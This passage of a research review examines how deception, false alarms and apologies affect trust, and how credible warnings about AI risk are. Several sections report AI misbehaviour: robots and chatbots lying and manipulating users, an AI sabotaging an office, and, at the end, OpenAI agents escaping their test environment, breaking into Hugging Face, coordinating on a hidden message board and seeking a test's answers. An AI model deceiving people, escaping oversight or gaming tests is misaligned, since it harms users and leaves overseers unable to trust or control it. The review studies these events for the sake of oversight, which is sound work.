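This research suggests that honest false alarms can make people less responsive to later warnings, though the effect is usually modest and sometimes too small to detect. People seem to keep responding when it takes little time or effort, when the possible harm is grave, and when they see the warning as a reasonable judgement under uncertainty. Repeated needless evacuations would therefore test their patience more than repeated needless trips to the basement.

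The evidence fits the idea that people forgive error more readily than deception, but it comes from comparing tornado warnings with vaccines, which differ in many other ways. A better test would give everyone the same false alarm, then tell half of them that the sender had made an honest mistake and the other half that the sender had known there was no danger.

### Participants whom researchers have deceived

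Psychologists often mislead participants about the purpose of an experiment, while most experimental economists refuse to. The economists worry that deceived participants will stop believing other researchers' instructions, including honest ones.

Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter tested this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008). Participants played a game in which they could send money to a partner and hope for some in return. The researchers led some to believe their computer partner was human, then told them the truth, and later invited everyone to a second study. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. Jamison and colleagues took this as qualified support for the economists' rule.

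In *The Importance of Being Honest?* (2020), Max Krasnow, Rhea Howard and Adar Eisenbruch found little evidence that earlier experience of deception changed how people behaved in standard economic games. This result is more reassuring than the previous one, but the two may be compatible. If deception mainly drives people away, those who still take part in research will behave much as they did before. A regulator that surveyed only people who still read its notices could similarly miss those it had driven away.

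Laboratory deception is also unusually mild, because the researcher soon admits it and the participant has usually lost nothing. Investors who withdrew money after Madoff's fraud was exposed had much better reason to worry about trusting another adviser than participants have to worry about trusting another researcher.

### The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers recently used AI to deceive people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for several months, posting more than 1,700 comments. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers also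 had an AI model guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument to that person.

The researchers themselves had told the moderators about the experiment after finishing it. They said they had read each comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish.

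The moderators' anger was directed fairly narrowly at the Zurich experiment, rather than at all research on persuasive AI. They contrasted that experiment with an OpenAI study that used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its users. But moderators are a small, well-informed group, so we can't tell from their complaint whether ordinary users now suspect one another of being bots, or would refuse an honest university's request to take part in a study.

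Reddit's public posts could help answer part of that. Researchers could count how often users of Change My View accused one another of being AI before and after the announcement, and compare the change with the change over the same period in a similar debating forum that had no such scandal. They would also need to know how many of the accusations were right.

### Which cases resemble deceptive AI

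In most of these cases, the deceiver belonged to the institution that people later distrusted, or posed as part of it. Public Health Service doctors deceived the men at Tuskegee, and CIA agents used a vaccination campaign as cover. An AI company whose chatbot lies to its users is much like the Public Health Service. An official whose face appears in a deepfake is more like a Pakistani vaccinator who had done nothing wrong but whom parents could not tell apart from someone who had.

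If an independent evaluator approves another company's AI model and the model later turns out to have deceived people, the evaluator's position will be closest to the SEC's after Madoff. It will have neither lied nor raised a false alarm, but people may ask why it failed to notice the deception, especially if someone had warned it. The Gallup results suggest that some of them would lose confidence in other overseers too.

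If the evaluator instead discovers the deception and makes it public, it is more like Heller at the Associated Press. None of these studies measured whether exposing the scandals increased trust in the journalists responsible, so they can't show whether exposing a deceptive AI system would increase trust in the evaluator.

Advisers who offered financial planning kept most of their clients' money. Honest AI overseers may not keep people's trust as well, because the advisers' clients knew them personally and most people have never dealt with an AI evaluator.

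The tornado research is a better guide to what happens when an evaluator's honest warning turns out to be wrong. But people who shelter from a tornado know within the hour whether it came, while a warning about a fault in an AI model may remain unresolved for years. If the company fixes the fault, the public may think there was never any danger. Acting on the warning could also mean giving up a useful product for months, which is more like evacuating than sheltering for an hour.

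## Experiments on repairing trust after deception

A false tornado alarm is a competence violation if people blame it on poor forecasting, while the CIA's fake vaccination campaign was an integrity violation. The same act can count as either, depending on how people explain it, and a response that repairs trust after one kind of violation can fail after the other.

### Apologies and denials

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of an applicant whose former employer said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version she had done it because she didn't know the tax code well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In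 a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. The table shows how students rated her integrity.

| Accusation and reply | No ruling | Found guilty | Found innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Deliberate fraud, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Deliberate fraud, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

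When there was no ruling, an apology worked better than a denial if the woman was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked much better if she was accused of fraud. Other students had rated her integrity at 5.11 before hearing the fraud accusation and 2.14 just afterwards. Compared with those ratings, a denial restored about three-quarters of the loss and an apology about a fifth.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. Most people assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest person cheats only when it pays. They therefore infer more from one dishonest act than from one honest act, which both kinds of people would do. They judge skill the opposite way, giving more weight to a single success than to a single failure, because a good accountant can have a bad day but a bad one can't easily do excellent work.

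Suppose a fifth of companies are dishonest and mislead customers in 30% of their dealings, while honest companies do so by accident in 1%. A customer who catches a company misleading her should raise her estimate of the chance that it is dishonest from 20% to 88%. An honest dealing should have lowered her estimate only to 15%. After catching the company, she would need ten honest dealings in a row to return to 20%.

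An apology confirms guilt but also signals an intention to change. After a mistake, the promise to do better is believable because the guilt reveals little about the person's character. Apologizing for a fraud confirms that the person is dishonest, so people have little reason to believe the promise, whereas a denial leaves some doubt about whether the person committed the fraud.

This gives guilty people a reason to lie. When the board found the applicant guilty of deliberate fraud, students thought no worse of her integrity if she had denied it than if she had admitted it and apologized. They were less willing to hire her after a denial, though, rating their willingness at 2.82 out of 7, compared with 4.07 after an apology. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli et al. found that denial also worked better than an apology for a company accused of corruption, even when the evidence of guilt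 was strong.

Denying a mistake is riskier. Students who learned that the applicant had falsely denied an error rated her integrity at 2.62, about the same as if she had committed fraud. The board's ruling mentioned "malfeasance", which may have made the error look deliberate, but students who read the same ruling after an apology still rated her at 4.60. If a company denies an innocent fault in its chatbot, people could likewise come to see the fault as a violation of integrity rather than competence.

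### A game with two betrayals

Kim's students judged a stranger on video and had nothing at stake. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 students played a seven-round game for money. In each round a student received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the student passed it, it grew to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had invented the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Students saw these decisions even when they had kept their money.

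The partner also lied to half the students, writing before each of the first two rounds that he would return $12. Before the third round, he sent some students a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology for taking so much, some both and some neither. The table shows the share of students who passed the money once the partner had begun to behave well, calculated from each group's average earnings. The long-run figures are projections from the researchers' statistical model.

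| Message before round 3 | No lies: rounds 3–6 | No lies: long run | Lies: rounds 3–6 | Lies: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

Two rounds of selfish behaviour did little lasting harm to trust unless the partner had also lied. Among students who got no message before round 3, the lies made no difference in that round, perhaps because few people in either group were still willing to pass. The gap between the two groups appeared once the partner was behaving well, reaching 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. The lies seem to have made his later good conduct less convincing, as one would expect if Kim's explanation is right.

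The partner's lies also made his promise much less effective. In round 3, a promise raised passing by 58 points among students who had not received lies, but by only about 7 points among those who had. Among students who had not been lied to, the promise sped up the recovery of trust but made no difference in the long run, because by then they had seen how the partner behaved.

The apology had no clear effect in either group. It expressed regret for taking the money but didn't mention the lies, explain them or offer compensation. Kim's applicant had also promised not to repeat the offence, which may account for some of the benefit of her apology.

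Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment had only five rounds of good behaviour, too few to support their conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. The projected gap of 37 points between students who were lied to and those who weren't has a standard error of 17, so the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 70. The lies also persuaded more students to pass their money in the first two rounds, when they got nothing back, and these losses may explain some of the lasting distrust.

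The experiment also made it easier for the partner to regain trust, because students who had given up on him still saw him return $9 every time. Someone who deletes a deceptive chatbot will probably never find out whether the next version is honest.

### Machines that deceive

Most research on repairing trust in robots concerns errors and technical failures, according to *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025). *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) is one of the few studies of an outright lie. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person each had to rush a dying friend to hospital. A robot assistant claimed to have detected police ahead and advised driving slowly. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police.

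The robot then gave one of five replies. None fully restored trust, but a simple "I am sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception. Among the apologies that admitted it, the one that explained why the robot had lied worked best. Rogers suggested that people tend to assume false information from a robot results from a malfunction. If so, an apology that doesn't mention the lie lets them treat an integrity violation as a competence violation.

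In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 participants each played a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot that promised not to freeze their spaceship and then did. Echo either celebrated or said it had hit the wrong button. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

| Echo's reaction and later reply | Players who froze Echo at their next chance |
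|---|---|
| "Wrong button", apology | 14% |
| "Wrong button", denial | 29% |
| Celebration, apology | 30% |
| Celebration, denial | 60% |

A denial evidently provokes people who have just watched the offence, whereas Kim's students had heard only a rumour. But the desire to retaliate faded in later rounds, and on a questionnaire after the game, players trusted the celebrating robot slightly more if it had denied the act than if it had apologised, though that difference could be chance. Although confessing was more honest, players who heard the celebrating robot confess agreed more strongly that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7) than players who heard it deny everything (5.05).

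In both experiments, people trusted a deceptive machine most when they could believe that it had malfunctioned. Sebo and colleagues warn against designing robots to exploit this.

### Machines that make mistakes or unwelcome choices

Results are mixed even for ordinary failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests this may be because the effect of a reply depends on the violation's type and timing, and on how many violations came before it.

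Kox and colleagues found that the effect of an explanation depends on what it reveals. They had 44 students follow a virtual soldier or robot through a simulated minefield until an explosive went off just ahead of them. On one mission the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak, and on another that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Students' ratings of the guide's concern for them rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 after the sensor explanation and fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the route explanation. Results were similar for human and robot guides, although 22 students per group is too few to rule out a difference.

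Giving a good reason can help a robot regain trust after it refuses a request. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people fight virtual fires with a robot that at one point declined to come. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5, whether the robot said only "I'm busy" or explained that it had to help someone evacuate. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among people who got the explanation and 6.21 among the others. The explanation had less benefit on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where trust fell by about six points out of 100 in both groups.

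Apologies and promises are less effective at repairing trust when a robot keeps failing. Esterwood and Robert had 164 people work with a robot that sometimes loaded the wrong boxes. According to the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, apologies and promises did more than denials to restore the robot's perceived integrity and benevolence. But Webb and colleagues report that when Esterwood and Robert tested repeated violations, no reply fully restored perceived integrity. They add that people may not have had time to recover before the robot failed again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also notes that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate.

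Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. In their own study, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Participants rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, even when it could say only that something might have gone wrong.

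Research on chatbot apologies has also concentrated on mistakes rather than deception. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people stories in which a chatbot gave sexist career advice, invented a citation or got a reservation time wrong. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they favoured a sympathetic one for the sexist advice. They had no clear preference among apologies for the invented citation, which was the error most like a lie. The researchers left out flattery and replies that lure users into traps, which would have been closer to deception. They also asked people which apology they preferred, not whether they would trust the chatbot again.

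### Trust that follows conduct

Many of these experiments treat a rise in trust as a success, which makes sense only if the system deserves the added trust. Suppose a chatbot answers honestly 60% of the time. After a scandal, its users estimate 55%, and an apology raises their estimate to 80%. Trust has gone up by 25 points, but the users' error has grown from 5 points to 20. If the company had first improved the chatbot so that it answered honestly 90% of the time, the same apology would have reduced their error from 35 points to 10.

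By this standard, the guide that admitted choosing the dangerous route gave a useful explanation. Students learned that it had put speed ahead of their safety, and they had less trust in its concern for them.

A better test of an apology would compare its effect when given by two systems, one that had stopped deceiving people and one that had not. If trust rose equally in both, the apology would only have made people more willing to believe a system, not better at telling honest systems from dishonest ones. None of these experiments made that comparison after a lie; in Schweitzer's game, for example, every partner reformed.

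Repair should therefore mean that trust rises because people have seen a system or its maker behave honestly, and would have stayed low if the deception had continued. The honest behaviour also has to be hard for a dishonest party to imitate. In the earlier example, a company needed ten honest dealings to restore its reputation. If dishonest companies mislead customers in only 5% of dealings when they know that someone is checking, the company would need 83. For the same reason, an AI system's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested. Unannounced checks by outsiders would do more to repair trust, provided the results reach people who have stopped using the system.

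Compensation may also help because, unlike an apology, it requires the deceiver to give something up. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which apologies and offers of penance both helped restore cooperation. But a rich company could pay its victims and carry on as before, so compensation can't replace evidence that the company has changed.

### When someone else did the deceiving

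In all these experiments, people blamed the party that was trying to repair trust. An overseer, by contrast, may have to repair trust after a company's chatbot has lied or a forger has used the overseer's name. Kim and colleagues recognised that people often have to answer for things they did not do, and their second experiment gives a hint about how to respond. When the board cleared the applicant of deliberate fraud, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied the charge and 3.39 if she had apologised for it. An evaluator that apologises for a company's deception out of politeness might similarly seem to have taken part in it.

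Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which must come from someone responsible for the wrong and include a commitment to reform. A chatbot can say it is sorry, but the company that makes it decides how the next version will behave, so a meaningful apology for the chatbot's lies would have to come from the company. An evaluator that failed to notice the lies could apologise for that failure, which is a competence violation, and say plainly that it had no part in the deception.

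None of these experiments tests whether an honest party can repair distrust caused by someone else's deception. Kim's innocent applicant was accused of doing something wrong herself. Longoni and colleagues came closer. They told people that two states' algorithms came from different contractors, which reduced the spillover from one to the other, but their experiment concerned errors, not deception. Participants in the DISARM study believed the researchers who admitted the chatbot's manipulation, but those researchers had ordered it.

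Schweitzer's game could be adapted to test whether one person's deception makes an honest stranger's promise less believable. After two rounds with a partner who lied, students would meet a new partner who promised to return $9. Other students would meet the same new partner after playing with someone who had kept the money without lying. Deception would have had this effect if the first group believed the promise less than the second. The researchers could also show some students a record of what the new partner had returned to other people, to test whether evidence of good conduct restores trust when a promise doesn't.

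Such a record would help only if students believed whoever kept it. In Kim's second experiment, the accountancy board's ruling affected trust more than the applicant's reply did, and students had no reason to doubt the board. An overseer whose honesty people doubt would need someone else to vouch for it.

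## Whether people believe warnings about AI risk

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people who have encountered deceptive AI become less likely to believe warnings about AI safety. Researchers have measured trust in AI after a deception, and separate polls have measured worry about AI and trust in the companies that make it.

The DISARM experiment comes closest to testing this, because the researchers ended it by admitting that the chatbot had been manipulating people, which was a true warning about an AI system. Smith and colleagues found that people who had already seen the manipulation exposed during the conversation still responded to the admission, lowering their rating of the advice's accuracy by a further 0.61 points and their intention to rely on it by 0.42. They would have ignored the admission if spotting a deception made people dismiss whatever they heard next. Both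 falls were larger among people who had seen no disclosures, probably because more of the admission was new to them.

However, an evaluator's warning that a popular model might deceive its users is less certain than a confession, and the company that makes the model may deny it.

Researchers could extend the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) to test directly whether deceptive AI makes people distrust honest warnings. Participants first said how much they trusted AI in general. Some then read a warning, and everyone talked to a chatbot that tried to change their mind and then answered the trust question again. The new experiment would give some people a deceptive chatbot and others an honest one, reveal which was which, and then show everyone a warning from a confirmed sender about an unrelated model. Some of these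 warnings would have to be baseless, so that researchers could tell whether people had become better at judging warnings or just more doubtful of all of them.

### How worried people are

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, which suggests they don't generally dismiss warnings about it. In a poll of 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in the United States, 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

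People can say AI is developing too fast without having any safety warning in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Minnesota truck driver said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, deals more directly with the risks people are warned about. It reports that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When people had to choose, though, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

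The number of people who seem to accept the gravest warnings depends heavily on the question. An online poll of 2,064 adults for Politico offered several levels of risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), while a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument asked whether extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

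| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | The risk is "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
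| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |

In The Argument's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top two issues. This group made up 25% of all voters. Some may feel they can do nothing about it, and others may use the word "likely" loosely. Either way, agreeing with a pollster that a danger exists is weak evidence that someone would give up a useful product because of it.

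In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data to see how much wording matters. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people choose a middle answer if they can. When the Pew Research Center asked 2026 respondents how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

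According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, despite three more years of deepfakes, cloned voices and misbehaving chatbots. Bentley University and Gallup asked a different question and found more recent movement. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and Gallup (2026) adds that young adults' views shifted most.

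None of these trends can show what caused the worry. The September polls came after both a burst of public warnings and the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so they can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the break-in.

### Whom people trust

Quinnipiac also asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none. Since 74% had little or no trust in these leaders and 73% of the same sample worried about human survival, at least 47% must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival.

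People can distrust someone without thinking he is lying. In the Politico poll, about half of adults said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing. If the two polls are roughly comparable, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere about the danger and still don't trust them.

Low trust may even make warnings more believable, because a person who thinks AI companies are reckless has one more reason to fear what they build. It makes reassurances less believable. Blue Rose Research (2026) reports on a survey of voters and describes them as suspicious of government and technology leaders who say AI will benefit everyone. An honest company may therefore find it easier to persuade the public that its model is dangerous than that it is safe.

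People do not trust governments much more than companies on AI. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% favour the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that both the administration and Congress take the risks too lightly.

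These are complaints that overseers do too little, nearly the opposite of dismissing them as alarmists. People evidently want oversight but doubt the institutions that would have to provide it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

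Scientists probably start from a better position. In October 2024, 76% of US adults told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That question did not mention AI, though, and many leading AI scientists work for the companies that the public distrusts. AI researchers also tend to be less pessimistic about AI than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 academics and industry professionals, mostly in Europe. Among the public, 83% thought AI was currently bad for society, compared with 46% of the practitioners. The exact figures are unreliable because participants were recruited through mailing lists and social media, but larger surveys have found a similar gap.

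None of these polls asked about outside evaluators or company safety teams. Most people have probably never heard of any, so a question about them might mainly measure how people feel about the word "independent".

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics accuse AI companies of warning about AI risk for two self-interested reasons. One is advertising, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The other is regulatory capture, in which established companies use fear to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

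Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made the second accusation in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Two years later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. The public is less cynical, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the sceptics a loud minority, citing the 26% in the Politico poll.

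Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Many others who give the same warning have no product to sell, and some lose money by giving it. Landymore describes a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". This is hard to read as a sales pitch, although a cynic could point out that the accusation still makes Anthropic's models sound powerful.

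Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks by pointing out that the company had supported a Californian safety law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A company trying to crush start-ups would have little reason to back that exemption. Checking the terms of a proposed law is a good way to test accusations of regulatory capture in general, because anyone can read them and see who would bear the cost.

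The calls for a slowdown are harder to judge. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading American companies cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. Slowing down costs a company sales, but if the leading companies all slow down together, none of them loses its position, and they may all save money.

A company can also believe its warning and profit from it. A listener needs to know how often the company would give the same warning if there were no danger. The hospital manager's estimate of the danger rose from 10% to 67% after a warning from the regulator, which warned about few safe models. If she thinks a company that wants publicity would warn about 90% of its dangerous models but also 60% of its safe ones, its warning raises her estimate from 10% to only 14%. If the company had to delay a profitable release whenever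 it gave a warning, and she thought this would cut the share of safe models it warned about to 10%, its warning would raise her estimate to 50%.

The charge that warnings are marketing gives listeners a reason to discount warnings that the sender loses nothing by making, but much less reason to discount those that hurt the sender or come from people with nothing to gain. It also can't show that the danger is absent, because the manager's estimate never falls below the 10% she began with.

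### Two models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. It said it feared people would use the full model for deception, spam and abuse, and called the decision an experiment that might be a mistake. Headlines reduced this to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results.

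OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Many people remember OpenAI's February 2019 warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. That description fits the headlines better than it fits what OpenAI wrote, which was mostly about what such models might make possible. GPT-2 itself did little harm, but the general worry was sound, since workers in scam operations now use ChatGPT every day to write to their victims. Whether the warning was honest depends on what OpenAI knew and believed at the time, which the quiet months that followed can't show. Outsiders had no good way to check the warning then because they didn't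 have the model to test. The episode may have made later warnings less believable, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Anthropic gave a warning that was easier to check in April 2026. It announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few dozen organisations got access first so they could fix their own systems. The flaws Anthropic cited included one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

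The accusation that warnings are marketing fits this case too, because the announcement brought Anthropic enormous publicity and some of the early access went to large companies that might become customers. However, OpenBSD's developers could examine the flaw and fix it without trusting Anthropic's motives. That supported the claim that the model could find serious flaws, but it remained a forecast that a general release would have led to disaster.

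### Who gives the warning, and how

The research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on American respondents. In the first round, it told them to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. People supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an overseer may not need to make people worry about it to gain support for safety rules.

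The political split has grown over time. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. One explanation is that people follow their own side's politicians, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings. Even so, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris. Conservatives who dismiss a warning from three technology executives might still listen to someone else.

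Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) shows that people can accept a warning about AI and still distrust the person giving it. The poll, run from March 23 to April 3, 2026, quoted Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked people to say in their own words whether they trusted him to manage the risks. Many took the warning seriously, but most did not trust him to do this, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the thing he warned about. Nobody saw the same warning from a different speaker, so the poll can't show how much Musk's name affected the answers.

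Other critics accept that the warnings may be sincere but say they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

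In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make individuals less concerned about AI's current harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about current harms. It adds that this leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

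The experiments also show that a few headlines can raise people's concern, so the public still responds to warnings. But they can't show whether people distinguish well-founded warnings from baseless ones, because a baseless headline might have raised concern just as much. The increase may also be short-lived, since the effects in Hoes's earlier experiments with fact-checks and tips had vanished within a week.

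### When the developer's own model deceives people

If a company warns that advanced AI may deceive its users, and its own chatbot then deceives them, the chatbot's behaviour is evidence for the warning. People don't have to trust the company to see that. They may well generalize from one AI to others. In an experiment by Manoli and colleagues, participants expected more wrongdoing from AIs in general after reading about one AI assistant that sabotaged an office.

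The same event makes the company look worse. Either it failed to notice the deception, which is a competence violation, or it knew and released the chatbot anyway, which many people would call an integrity violation. If the company had published test results showing that the model sometimes lied, the deception confirms what it said, though customers may ask why it released the model anyway. If it had advertised the model as honest, customers have also caught the company making a false claim.

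Belief that AI is dangerous and distrust of the company that makes it can rise together. Suppose a careful company approves all its safe models and only 10% of its dangerous ones, while a careless company approves everything. Before a scandal, a customer thinks that 20% of new models are dangerous and that there is an 80% chance the company is careful. If the company approves its next model, she should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 7%. After the scandal, she thinks that 40% of new models are dangerous and that the company is as likely to be careless as careful. If the company approves a model now, she should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 27%.

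If the company instead announces that its next model has failed its safety tests, she should believe it completely in both cases, since in this example neither kind of company ever fails a safe model. The scandal has quadrupled her doubt about the company's reassurances without changing her belief in its warnings. Similarly, in the answers about Musk, many people accepted his warning but would not trust him with the solution.

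A customer would be less likely to believe a company's warning about AI if she suspected the company of exaggerating dangers for publicity. A deceptive chatbot could add to that suspicion if people decided that the company had staged or overstated the problem. It would help if an outside evaluator reproduced the deception, because the evidence would no longer depend on the company's word. That evidence would do less to support the company's promise that the next model is safe, which the customer can't check by looking at what the last one did.

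## Incident disclosure and the credibility of AI oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. OpenAI admitted responsibility within days, let outsiders investigate and published a long account of what had gone wrong, but California still sued the company.

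### From the break-in to the lawsuit

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The remaining details emerged gradually over the following months.

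| Date (2026) | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face: an AI agent of unknown origin had broken in |
| July 21 | OpenAI: the agents were ours |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI: the agents had also used a few accounts on other services, and outside researchers would investigate |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff, at a security conference: the agents had shared a secret message board, and the trouble began in May |
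| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers: full reports |
| November 16 | California: OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Its account of the discovery left out a good deal. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI explained that its alert had come on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

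It also announced changes that outsiders could later check. For example, when a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

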